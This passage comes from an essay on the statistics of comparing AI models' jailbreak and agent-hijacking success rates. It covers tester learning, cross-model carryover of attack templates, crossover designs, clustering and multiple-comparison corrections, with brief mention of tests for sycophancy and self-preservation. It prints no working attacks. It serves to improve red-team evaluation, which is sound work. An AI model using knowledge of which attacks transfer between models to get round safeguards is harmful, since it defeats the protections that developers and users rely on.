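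Similarly, GPT-5.1 joined the hijacking competition only for its last wave. Attackers' success rate against it comes only from that wave, when the scenarios were different and the attackers had more experience, so it isn't directly comparable with their rate against GPT-5.

### Signs of learning in the hijacking competition

Dziemian and colleagues tried to stop reputation from influencing which models people attacked. They replaced the models' names with invented ones, chosen separately for each participant, and listed the models alphabetically by those names. The model at the top was selected by default, so the default was effectively random. Using different names for each participant also made it harder for participants to tell each other which model was weak.

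Participants could still switch models and scenarios whenever they liked, and effort was uneven, with 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so their habits largely determined the results, and the rates are less precise than you would expect from the number of attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues argue that the differences between models are nevertheless real. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 people, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. This eases concern about the number of attackers, but not about who they were. With 464 participants and 13 models, those figures mean that the average participant attacked only about four models, so different models had partly different attackers. Counting people also gives an expert with 5,000 attempts the same weight as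 a visitor with three.

The size of the gap is the stronger argument. Attacks on Gemini succeeded at 17 times the rate of attacks on Opus 4.5, and only an extremely large difference in testers' skill could produce that gap between equally safe models. A much smaller difference in skill could explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%.

The researchers also plotted successes against attempts for each model. The lines were roughly straight, which suggests that practice had little effect overall, since steady improvement should make them curve upwards. However, the competition introduced new scenarios between waves, and testers who had mastered one scenario could move on to a harder one, either of which would hide some improvement.

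The lines for Gemini and two other models bent somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, when the models began to break more often, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and were reusing it. Sharp bends for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 coincided with the discovery of attack templates that worked on many models. One participant used a single template, with small changes in wording, to get 63 successes across nine models and 21 scenarios. The effect of this carryover on the attack success rate against a model depended partly on which models that participant happened to attack after finding the template.

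Feedback affects how quickly testers learn. In another of its 2025 rounds, Gray Swan showed competitors the models' reasoning, the judge's criteria and the scores. An attack had to work in several test cases to count, and about 7% of submissions succeeded. If testers can read one model's full reasoning and only a summary of another's, they will probably learn the first model's weaknesses sooner, even if they spend equal time on both.

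### When developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for behaviour such as sycophancy, self-preservation and support for misuse. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, and said that knowing its own models so well made a fair, exact comparison difficult.

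Testers' familiarity with a developer's own models can make those models score worse in a comparison. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model follows the system prompt when a user pushes it not to. The test uses conversations that human red-teamers found while working on particular OpenAI models, which the company then replayed word for word on the other models. Both Claude models scored higher than o3. OpenAI said this was to be expected because the examples targeted its own models, and that Claude might have other weaknesses the test didn't cover. The result resembles the invented case in which a team keeps the 100 attacks that broke A.

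A test can also favour the models of the company that designed it. OpenAI's jailbreak test used 60 questions chosen to cover what OpenAI's policies forbid, each in about 20 variations. A company trains its models to follow its own policies, so its models have an advantage wherever another developer's policies differ. The automated grader may also be better at recognising the refusals it was built around. Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on this test, but after reading many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which made more mistakes on Claude.

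Having two teams each test both models can separate the effect of familiarity from a real difference in safety. Suppose team 1 knows model A well, team 2 knows model B well, and both use the same goals, budget and judge. Team 1 succeeds 30% of the time on A and 20% on B, while team 2 succeeds 20% of the time on A and 30% on B. Either team's results alone would suggest that the model it knows is less safe by 10 points, but both models average 25%. The difference comes from familiarity, provided that the teams know their own models about equally well. This calculation can't be done for the 2025 exercise because the two companies ran different tests.

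### Crossover designs

If the same testers have to attack both models, the team can at least control the order. In a crossover design, each tester attacks several models in a randomly assigned order. Medical researchers use crossover trials for stable conditions such as chronic pain, where each patient can take both drugs in turn.

When each tester attacks both models, each serves as their own control. A tester's skill raises or lowers the success rate on both models, so differences in skill largely drop out of the comparison.

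In an invented case, both models have a true success rate of 20%, and practice adds 10 percentage points to whichever model comes second. Half the testers attack A first and half attack B first:

| | A first | B first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Success rate on B | 30% | 20% | 25% |

Balancing the order cancels the effect of practice on the gap between the models. Both averages are still 5 points higher than an unpractised tester would achieve.

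Now suppose that the second model's rate rises because of carryover instead. Lessons from A add 15 points to the success rate on B, but lessons from B add only 5 points on A:

| | A first | B first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on A | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Success rate on B | 35% | 20% | 27.5% |

B looks 5 points weaker than A even though the two are equally safe and the order is perfectly balanced. In general, if what testers learn on A adds c points on B, and what they learn on B adds d points on A, the false gap is (c − d) / 2. Adding testers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

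Carryover between AI models seems to be lopsided. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern in the 2025 challenge, along with signs that models from the same developer share weaknesses. A tester who goes from Opus to Qwen therefore has a good chance of bringing something useful, while one who goes the other way probably doesn't. In a balanced crossover, this would exaggerate the stronger model's lead.

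This evidence is limited because it covers only 44 attacks, and the people who broke Opus may have been the best attackers. In the 2025 data, attacks found on o3 also transferred unusually well, but testers reached o3 only after weeks of practice, so their skill may explain part of that.

### Detecting carryover

Drug trials deal with carryover by waiting between treatments until the effects of the first drug have worn off, a gap called a washout period. A week's break might reduce a tester's fatigue, but it won't make them forget an attack that worked.

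Testers can look for uneven carryover by adding each person's two success rates. In the example, those who started with A total 55 points (20 + 35), and those who started with B total 45 (20 + 25). Practice adds the same amount to both totals, so the 10-point difference reflects carryover, and half of that difference is the false gap of 5 points.

Subtracting the 5 points gives exactly the same answer as discarding the results from everyone's second model and comparing only the first, where both rates were 20%. It also loses the main benefit of the design, which is comparing the models within the same tester, because the people who started with A and those who started with B are different people. The check for carryover has the same weakness. If testers' totals vary from 20 to 80 because some are far more skilled than others, a difference of 10 between two small groups could easily be chance.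 So finding no clear carryover among ten testers is not a good reason to assume there wasn't any.

It is safer to recruit enough testers that the results from each tester's first model are informative by themselves, and to report these next to the full crossover results. If the two disagree, the first-model results are less precise but free of practice and carryover effects.

Balancing also gives the right difference between the models only if practice adds a fixed number of points to the success rate. If practice doubles the rate instead, and the true rates are 4% for A and 8% for B, the averages will be 6% and 12%. The ratio is still right, but the difference has grown from 4 points to 6.

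### Balanced orders for four models

With four models, there are 24 possible orders, but four of them are enough to balance the test:

| Group of testers | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each model appears once in every position, which balances the effects of practice. Each model also comes right after every other model exactly once. For example, B comes right after A in group 1, after D in group 3 and after C in group 4.

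Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) would put each model in each position once, but it wouldn't balance which model comes straight before which. B would come straight after A in three of the four orders and never straight after C or D. If attacks on A transferred particularly well, they would hurt B's results more than the others'.

Balancing the test orders can't remove uneven carryover. If A is the strongest model and what testers learn from attacking it works on the others too, attack success rates against B, C and D will rise whenever A is tested before them, while the rate against A gets no comparable increase. The design spreads this effect evenly over B, C and D, so it allows a fair comparison among those three but may still overstate A's advantage over them.

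Each group needs the same number of testers, so the total should be a multiple of four. An odd number of models takes twice as many orders as models, so three models need six orders and a competition with 13 models needs 26. A team also can't expect a volunteer to attack 13 models with equal care. A large study would do better to assign each tester three or four models, chosen so that the same number of testers attack both models in every pair.

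### Fresh testers for each model

The surest way to prevent carryover is to have each tester attack only one model, assigned at random. This design needs more testers to reach the same precision, because differences in skill between testers no longer cancel out when the models are compared.

Suppose testers' personal success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ignoring all other sources of chance, estimating the difference between two models to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 31 testers per model, or 62 in total. In a crossover, only the difference between each tester's two results matters. If that difference has a standard deviation of 4 points, ten testers are enough to estimate its average to within about 3 points, but carryover could make the estimate wrong.

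Testers also have to keep their discoveries to themselves. Gray Swan's community has grown to about 15,000 people on the chat service Discord, by Kahn's account. In a community like that, attacks can spread between members, so a tester who has never used model A may still try attacks on model B that others learned from A.

Fresh testers are much easier to get when the attacker is a language model. A team can start a new copy with an empty memory for each model it tests, or even for each goal. The copies have identical skill and can't learn from one another.

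But resetting an attacker doesn't remove what it learnt in training. In July 2026 OpenAI described an automated attacker it had trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other (*GPT-Red*, 2026). An attacker trained inside one company has presumably practised mostly on that company's models. Using it to compare those models with a competitor's would raise the same question of familiarity as the 2025 cross-tests, even if nobody updated it during the comparison.

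### What surgeons do about skill

In surgical trials, as in red-teaming, the result depends on who does the work. A surgeon's results with a new operation typically improve over the early cases, a pattern known as the learning curve. If a trial compares a new operation with one the surgeons have performed for years, the new one may do worse only because they are still learning it.

One response is to require surgeons to have done a minimum number of operations before joining the trial. Red-teamers could similarly practise on a model outside the comparison until their success rate levels off. A model that is easy to break is best for this, because if only 2% of attempts succeed, it would take hundreds of attempts to see whether anyone was improving. But testers who have stopped improving on an easy model may still have a lot to learn about a hard one.

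In a 2005 *BMJ* paper, *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials*, Devereaux and colleagues proposed a different solution. In a conventional surgical trial, each surgeon performs both operations, including the one they know less well. In an expertise-based trial, a computer randomly assigns each patient to one of two groups of surgeons, each of which specialises in one of the operations and performs only that one. Every patient then gets a surgeon who is experienced in the operation.

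For red-teaming, this would mean randomly assigning each attack goal to specialists in model A or specialists in model B. This design suits a threat model in which determined attackers have time to study their target. It also deliberately includes familiarity in the test of both models, so that it isn't an accidental advantage for testers of one.

One group of specialists may be more skilled than the other. Surgeons who choose the more difficult operation may be more gifted, and the best attackers may choose the most popular AI model. Testing both groups on a reference model that neither knows well can help detect this. Suppose A's specialists succeed 30% of the time on A and 20% on the reference model, while B's specialists succeed 30% of the time on B but only 10% on the reference model. B's specialists seem to be weaker attackers, yet they succeed as often on B as A's specialists do on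 A, so B is probably easier to break. Comparisons between specialists can't include a newly released model, because nobody has had time to specialise in it.

### Hiding the models' names

Testers who know which model they are attacking may give up sooner if it has a reputation for safety, or start with techniques they have used on it before. Hiding the models' names, as the competitions did, makes both less likely.

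Code names work better when each participant sees a different set. In its results for the 2025 challenge, Gray Swan lists a single code name for each model, such as Capella for Llama 3.3 70B. If every participant saw the same names, word that Capella was easy to break could spread through the whole community. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different set of names, which prevents this.

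Like the people who label answers, testers may still recognise a model by its style, and they have hours of conversation in which to do it. Some models will name their developer if asked. The most experienced testers do most of the testing and are the most likely to recognise these signs.

A team can measure how often this happens by asking testers which model they attacked. In an invented example, 40 testers each attack one of two models, and 28 of them (70%) identify it correctly. If all 40 were guessing, 28 or more would be correct less than 1% of the time. If a share r of the testers recognise the model and the rest guess, the expected share of correct answers is r + (1 − r) / 2. Setting this equal to 0.7 gives r = 0.4, so about 40% of the testers recognised their model.

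Testers who break a model easily may conclude that it is the one with the poor reputation, just as patients who feel better tend to guess that they got the real drug. Their success would then have led them to the correct guess, rather than knowledge of the model having led to their success. Asking testers to guess the model after their first few messages, before anyone has succeeded, avoids most of this problem. Asking for their reasons also helps to distinguish guesses based on a familiar turn of phrase from guesses based on how the attack went.

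Hiding the models' names also doesn't prevent carryover or stop testers from choosing targets based on earlier results. A tester whose attack works on "Model 3" will try it on "Model 7" without knowing who made either, and will spend more and more time on whichever model keeps failing. To prevent that shift, a team has to assign the models, goals and time in advance, which takes away some of the freedom that makes human testers good at finding flaws. A team that wants both a controlled comparison and free exploration can run the assigned comparison first, let testers explore freely afterwards, and keep the two sets of results separate.

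## Chance differences and multiple comparisons

Even with a perfect judge, equal budgets and testers who learn nothing during the test, a team that repeated its test would get different counts. In the running example, attacks succeeded on 4 of 100 attempts against model A and 9 of 100 against model B. If every attempt against either model had the same 6.5% chance of success, the two counts would still differ by five or more in about one test out of five.

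A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the difference between two success rates, the usual formula is

(p_B − p_A) ± 1.96 × √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ],

where p is the measured rate and n the number of attempts. The square root is the standard error, here about 3.5 points. The interval is therefore 5 ± 6.8, or roughly −2 to +12 points. B could be 12 points weaker than A, or slightly safer.

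Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is too strict a test, because they can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. For example, with 40 successes in 1,000 attempts on one model and 60 in 1,000 on another, the separate intervals (2.8% to 5.2% and 4.5% to 7.5%) overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a Bayesian calculation answers a more direct question, namely how likely it is that one model is truly weaker. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible before the test, the counts of 4 and 9 make it about 92% likely that B breaks more often than A. A buyer who has to choose today and sees no other difference between the models could reasonably pick A on that basis, but someone who wants to publish the claim that B is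 less safe should want a higher probability.

### Few successes, or none

The formula above assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve around the true rate, which is a poor approximation when successes are rare. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the true success rate were certain to be zero. With one to three successes in 100, the interval extends below zero.

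In simulated tests of 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, and coverage is much worse near the ends of that range. If a model breaks on 1% of attempts, a test of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of recording no successes, which gives a zero-width interval that excludes the true rate.

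Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that standard software includes. The two formulas give these results for 100 attempts:

| Successes | Bell-curve interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.2% to 7.8% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 9 | 3.4% to 14.6% | 4.8% to 16.2% |

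Combining the two models' Wilson intervals gives an interval of −2 to +13 points for the gap between A and B, so the simpler formula caused little error in this case.

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, follows from the same reasoning as FAR.AI's minimum price for models it couldn't break. For 1,000 attempts, the upper limit is about 0.3%. An attacker who made 10,000 attempts at that rate would succeed about 30 times.

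A model with zero breaks also isn't clearly safer than one with a few. Suppose one model breaks 0 times in 1,000 attempts and another breaks 3 times in 1,000. If the two were equally safe, all three breaks would come from the same model a quarter of the time.

### Attempts that resemble one another

The calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, but in red-teaming they rarely are. A skilled tester's attempts succeed more often than a novice's, some goals are easier than others, and one good technique can produce dozens of successes. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, the 1,179 people with at least one successful break averaged 133 each.

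Statisticians call such groups clusters, and they measure how alike the attempts within a cluster are with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if attempts by the same tester are no more alike than attempts by different testers, and 1 if they always have the same result. If each cluster contains m attempts, the variance of the success rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

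With 20 attempts per tester and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. A hundred attempts then give as much information as 34 independent ones, and intervals should be 1.7 (√2.9) times as wide. If five different testers had attacked each model in the running example, the interval for the gap would run from about −7 to +17 points.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula on real capability tests. One experiment scored a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the ten-template sets, intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. The spread increased 3.5-fold, compared with the 2.8-fold the formula predicted,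 mainly because the 100-template sets used up much of the available pool and so varied unusually little. A red-team test made of ten rewordings of each of ten prompts would have the same weakness as the ten-template sets.

In that experiment ρ was 0.74, but for programming tasks taken from the same software project it was only 0.037. Red-teamers therefore can't use a value from another kind of test and have to estimate ρ from a pilot or from earlier results. Waiting for the final data to estimate it may not work. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole software projects from the test itself, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. Even with a correction based on a pilot, the intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time when the measure was the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, which is the same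 type of measure as ASR@k.

Related questions matter in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Allowing for the groups made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3 times as large. (Miller works at Anthropic.)

Published red-team results don't always allow for correlation between attempts by the same person. Dziemian and colleagues report that attacks on tool-using agents succeeded 4.82% of the time, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%, about the width expected if all attempts were independent. But their participants averaged 585 attempts each, and a few of them dominated. Correlation could change the conclusions drawn from close results in that competition, such as the success rates of 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and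 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. With 20,000 independent attempts on each, roughly the average per model, the interval for the gap would be 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. If those attempts came from 140 people per model, and the correlation between one person's attempts (ρ) was only 0.02, the interval would be −0.1 to 0.7 points, which includes zero.

Attempts also cluster by scenario. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts when the agent operated a computer screen and 8.9% when it used other tools, but only eight scenarios involved a screen. Dziemian and colleagues note that without those eight, Gemini would still have been the easiest model to hijack, but by a much smaller margin. More attempts on the same eight scenarios would give a more precise success rate for them but would not show how Gemini would do on new ones.

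### Comparing models on the same goals

When both models face the same goals, a team can compare them goal by goal. Hard goals tend to be hard for both, so much of the variation between goals cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B ),

where SE_A and SE_B are the models' separate standard errors and r is the correlation between their results across goals. If the two standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Miller recommends this as a free gain in precision, and *evalstats*, the software package described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), also favours intervals on paired differences. It refuses to report any statistics on fewer than 15 items.

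Suppose that in the running example both models faced the same 100 goals, with one attempt at each, and B broke on all four goals that A broke on plus five more. The paired formula gives an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 points, which excludes zero. But the formula again relies on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when only five goals separate the models. If A and B were equally safe, each of those five goals would be equally likely to favour either model, and all five would favour the same one 1 time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold. Any other overlap between A's four successful attacks and B's nine would give weaker evidence, so pairing can't make this difference significant at the 5% level.

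Teams that attack each goal several times should average the attempts for each goal before comparing models, since repeated attempts at one goal are a cluster. Repeated attempts help detect smaller differences, but only up to a limit, beyond which the test needs new goals. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a test with 198 questions could reliably detect was 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. By the same formula, even unlimited answers wouldn't bring it below about 6.6.

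Miller also warns against turning down a model's randomness setting to get steadier scores. That changes the system under test, and it can increase the variation between questions.

### Models with terms for testers and goals

Pairing works neatly when every tester attacks every goal on every model. Competition data are much more ragged, and a hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, can handle them. It estimates everything at once:

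log-odds of success = overall level + model + tester + goal.

The log-odds is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which lets effects add up without pushing a probability below 0 or above 1. The team wants to estimate the model term. The tester and goal terms account for differences in tester skill and goal difficulty, and the analysis estimates how much these vary. A team could also add a term for technique.

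A tester with one success in two attempts has a raw success rate of 50%, but two attempts are weak evidence of high skill. A hierarchical model accounts for this through partial pooling, which moves that estimate most of the way back towards the average but barely changes the estimate for a tester with 500 successes in 1,000 attempts.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for such analyses and say it works with fewer than 20 results per test. Their worked examples use terms for the AI model and the subject area instead of testers, but the structure is the same. A later comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that methods that ignore the grouping can show differences between models that aren't real. When data were scarce, the hierarchical estimates of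 one effect were four times more stable than those from resampling whole clusters.

The method has conditions that red-team data may not meet. If one group of testers attacked only A and another attacked only B, no analysis can separate the testers' skill from the models' safety. The software will give no warning and will attribute part of the difference in results to each, based on its starting assumptions. Those assumptions also need to suit the data. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues assume that success rates are probably near the middle of the scale and that models differ little, which suits exam scores. But in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, success rates were a few per cent, and the odds of success against the weakest model were 18 times those against the strongest. A team that kept the same settings and had little data would find the models much more alike than they are.

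Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky because a model with only 20 attempts has a wide interval, which could easily contain another model's. Showing that two models are about equally safe requires deciding before the test how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

Runs can also vary more than this kind of statistical model predicts. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) found that repeated runs of the same tests, especially with agents, often differ by more than independent trials would. Allowing for the extra variation left the ranking of agents almost unchanged but showed that standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

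### How many attempts are enough

A team can work out in advance how large a test it needs. It chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and the chance of detecting it, called the power, which is usually 80%. The number of independent attempts per model is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) ] / (p_A − p_B)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power. Telling a 4% rate from a 2% rate takes 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 attempts on each model. If each tester makes 20 attempts and ρ is 0.1, the design effect of 2.9 raises this to about 3,300.

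| True success rates | Independent attempts per model | With 20 attempts per tester and ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 550 | 1,600 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 3,300 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,320 | 6,700 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 13,500 |

Every row shows a twofold difference, but detecting it takes more attempts when the models are safer. A test of fixed size therefore becomes steadily worse at ranking models as their safeguards improve.

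The 3,300 attempts would take 165 testers per model. Fewer testers could make more attempts each, but with ρ = 0.1, fewer than 114 testers per model couldn't reach 80% power however many attempts they made. These figures apply when each model has different testers, and a crossover design would usually need fewer testers.

The test in the running example was far too small. Even if the true rates were exactly 4% and 9%, 100 attempts per model would give only a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. The team would need about 380 independent attempts per model to raise that chance to 80%. Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 100 attempts per model, the observed gap must be about 7 points to be significant, so any team that detected the true gap of 5 points would overestimate it.

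Teams sometimes keep attacking until the difference becomes significant. If they check after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. They should fix the number of attempts in advance or use a stricter threshold at each check.

### Forty-five comparisons at once

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single comparison, but a leaderboard allows many. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally safe and the 45 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Testing each pair separately in five domains of harm would take 225 tests, and about 11 would be significant by chance. The 24 models that Gray Swan ranked in November 2026 form 276 pairs.

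The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in several pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models 2,000 times. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% expected from independent tests. For ten equal models, the overlap lowers the figure from 90% to roughly 63%. The expected number of false findings is still 5% of the tests, but the overlap makes them tend to occur together.

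Statisticians call this problem multiplicity. Four common corrections for it give different answers on the same data. In an invented study, a team compares two models in six domains of harm. For each domain, it calculates a p-value, the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal there. Without correction, five of the six gaps would count as statistically significant.

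| Domain | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Cyber | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Harassment | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Biology | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Chemistry | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Privacy | 0.300 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

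Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Only the fraud result passes the stricter threshold.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and always finds at least as many significant differences. It takes the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with 5% divided by the number of tests remaining, first six, then five, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the differences in fraud and cyber are significant, and the difference in harassment is not. There is little reason to prefer Bonferroni, except that it is easy enough to do in your head.

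Controlling the false discovery rate allows some false findings but limits their expected share of all findings, here to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the smallest p-value with 1/6 of 5%, the next with 2/6 of 5%, and so on, then accepts every result up to the last one that meets its threshold. This adds harassment and biology, for a total of four findings. The method suits a developer who wants a list of weaknesses to investigate and can tolerate a false lead. The 5% limit is guaranteed for independent tests and for some kinds of related tests, but not all kinds.

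With a fixed order of tests, the team ranks the questions by importance before seeing any results, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Suppose the order is biology, chemistry, cyber, privacy, fraud and harassment. The differences in biology, chemistry and cyber are significant, but the one in privacy isn't, so testing stops there. The team can claim a difference in biology that wouldn't have been significant under Bonferroni or Holm, but it can't claim the one in fraud, despite a p-value of 0.001. The method is valid only if the team set the order beforehand.

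These corrections require more attempts. Bonferroni's threshold for 45 pairs is 0.05/45, or about 0.0011, which raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to 3.26. Telling 4% from 2% then takes about 2,440 independent attempts per model instead of 1,140, and about 7,100 with the clustering described above. Comparing nine models with a single reference model, instead of comparing every pair, cuts the tests from 45 to nine and the independent attempts to about 1,900 per model.

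### Which published differences survive

Mandujano Reyes also compared six small open models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after correction with either the Bonferroni or the Holm method. For one of those three, a slightly different but equally defensible analysis gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the threshold of 0.0033.

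*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on an exam benchmark of 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between first and second place. Without the correction, all three would have been significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so the analysis couldn't compare the models question by question and may have missed a real difference. Few red-team studies have nearly as many separate goals as this benchmark has questions, and many report smaller gaps between neighbours than these.

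Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with one overall test of whether the models differ, then testing the pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons. The correction still matters after the overall test finds a difference. If nine models are equal and a tenth is much weaker, the overall test will detect a difference, but tests of the 36 pairs among the nine equal models can still produce false positives.

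### When separate questions need no correction

Medical researchers face the same issue in trials with several treatment groups, and they disagree about whether every such trial needs a correction. Drug regulators generally expect one if any of several results would support the same claim, as when a company tests three doses and will call the drug effective if any of them works. Many statisticians see less need for one when a trial compares unrelated drugs with a single control group to save money, since nobody would ask for a correction if each drug had its own trial. Under the ICH's general guideline on trial statistics, researchers should describe their correction in the analysis plan or explain why they think they don't need one.

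The same distinction applies to red-teaming. A hospital that has already narrowed its choice to two assistants is making one comparison, and the other eight models on the leaderboard are irrelevant to it. An organisation that tests ten models and announces whichever differences are significant is making 45 comparisons, any of which could appear significant by chance, so it needs a correction. Comparing every model with the same reference model adds another complication, as a shared control group does in trials. If unusually few attacks on the reference model succeed by chance, all nine rivals will look weak.

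Luettgau and colleagues argue that a hierarchical analysis needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates all the models jointly and pulls extreme results towards the rest. This is a respectable position in Bayesian statistics, and the pulling does reduce exaggeration at both ends of a ranking. But the analysis sets no fixed limit on the chance of a false finding, and three or four models provide little information about how far to pull the results.

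### Ranks are estimates too

A leaderboard's order is as uncertain as the rates behind it. If attacks had a true success rate of 4% against each of ten models, and testers made 1,000 independent attempts on each, the best model would score about 3% and the worst about 5% on average. The worst would then appear to break over one and a half times as often as the best, even though all ten are equally robust. The top model in a close field has probably had some luck, and its rate will tend to rise in the next test.

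Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed confidence sets for ranks and applied them to neighbourhoods and to countries' school results. The basic idea is to test every pair, correcting for multiple comparisons, and then count the significant differences. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly safer. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly less safe.

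Here is the result for five invented models with 1,000 independent attempts each, using Bonferroni's correction for the ten pairs:

| Model | Measured success rate | Rank on the leaderboard | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0% | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Q | 2.0% | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| R | 4.0% | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| S | 4.5% | 4 | 3 to 4 |
| T | 9.0% | 5 | 5 |

T is clearly last, but either P or Q could be first, even though Q's rate is twice P's. These results are enough to avoid the worst model but not to identify the best one. Clustering would widen most of these ranges. A leaderboard could print each model's range beside its name without further testing.

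### Results that never appear

All of these methods assume that readers see every result. Chatbot Arena is a popular leaderboard on which the public votes for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few developers could test many versions of a model there privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and whose complaint about unequal treatment led to the study.

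The same practice would distort a red-team ranking. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all with a true attack success rate of 4%, and commissions 500 independent attempts on each. The lowest of the ten results will be about 2.7% on average. If the developer publishes only that one, the model appears a third safer than it is, and readers can't tell that nine other versions were tested. A confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because its formula is meant for one test of one model. If the developer tested the chosen version again with new attempts, the expected result would be 4%.

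Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish the score of every version submitted, not let developers withdraw scores, and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three. Testers can also select results. A firm that compares two models in five domains with three judges has 15 results, and could choose just one for a press release.

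## Changes in models, safeguards and attacks over time

The sample sizes in the last section apply only if a model stays the same throughout the test. In the running example, B's provider updated its filters after the first 50 of the team's 100 attempts. Suppose 7 of the first 50 attempts succeeded and 2 of the last 50. The update may have cut the success rate from 14% to 4%, but with so few attempts the 95% interval for the change runs from a 21-point fall to a 1-point rise, so the team can't tell whether the new filters work.

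Version drift is any change in a model or its safeguards during or between tests, whether or not the provider announces it. Attacks also change over time, and they become less effective at different rates on different models.

### What a dated identifier fixes

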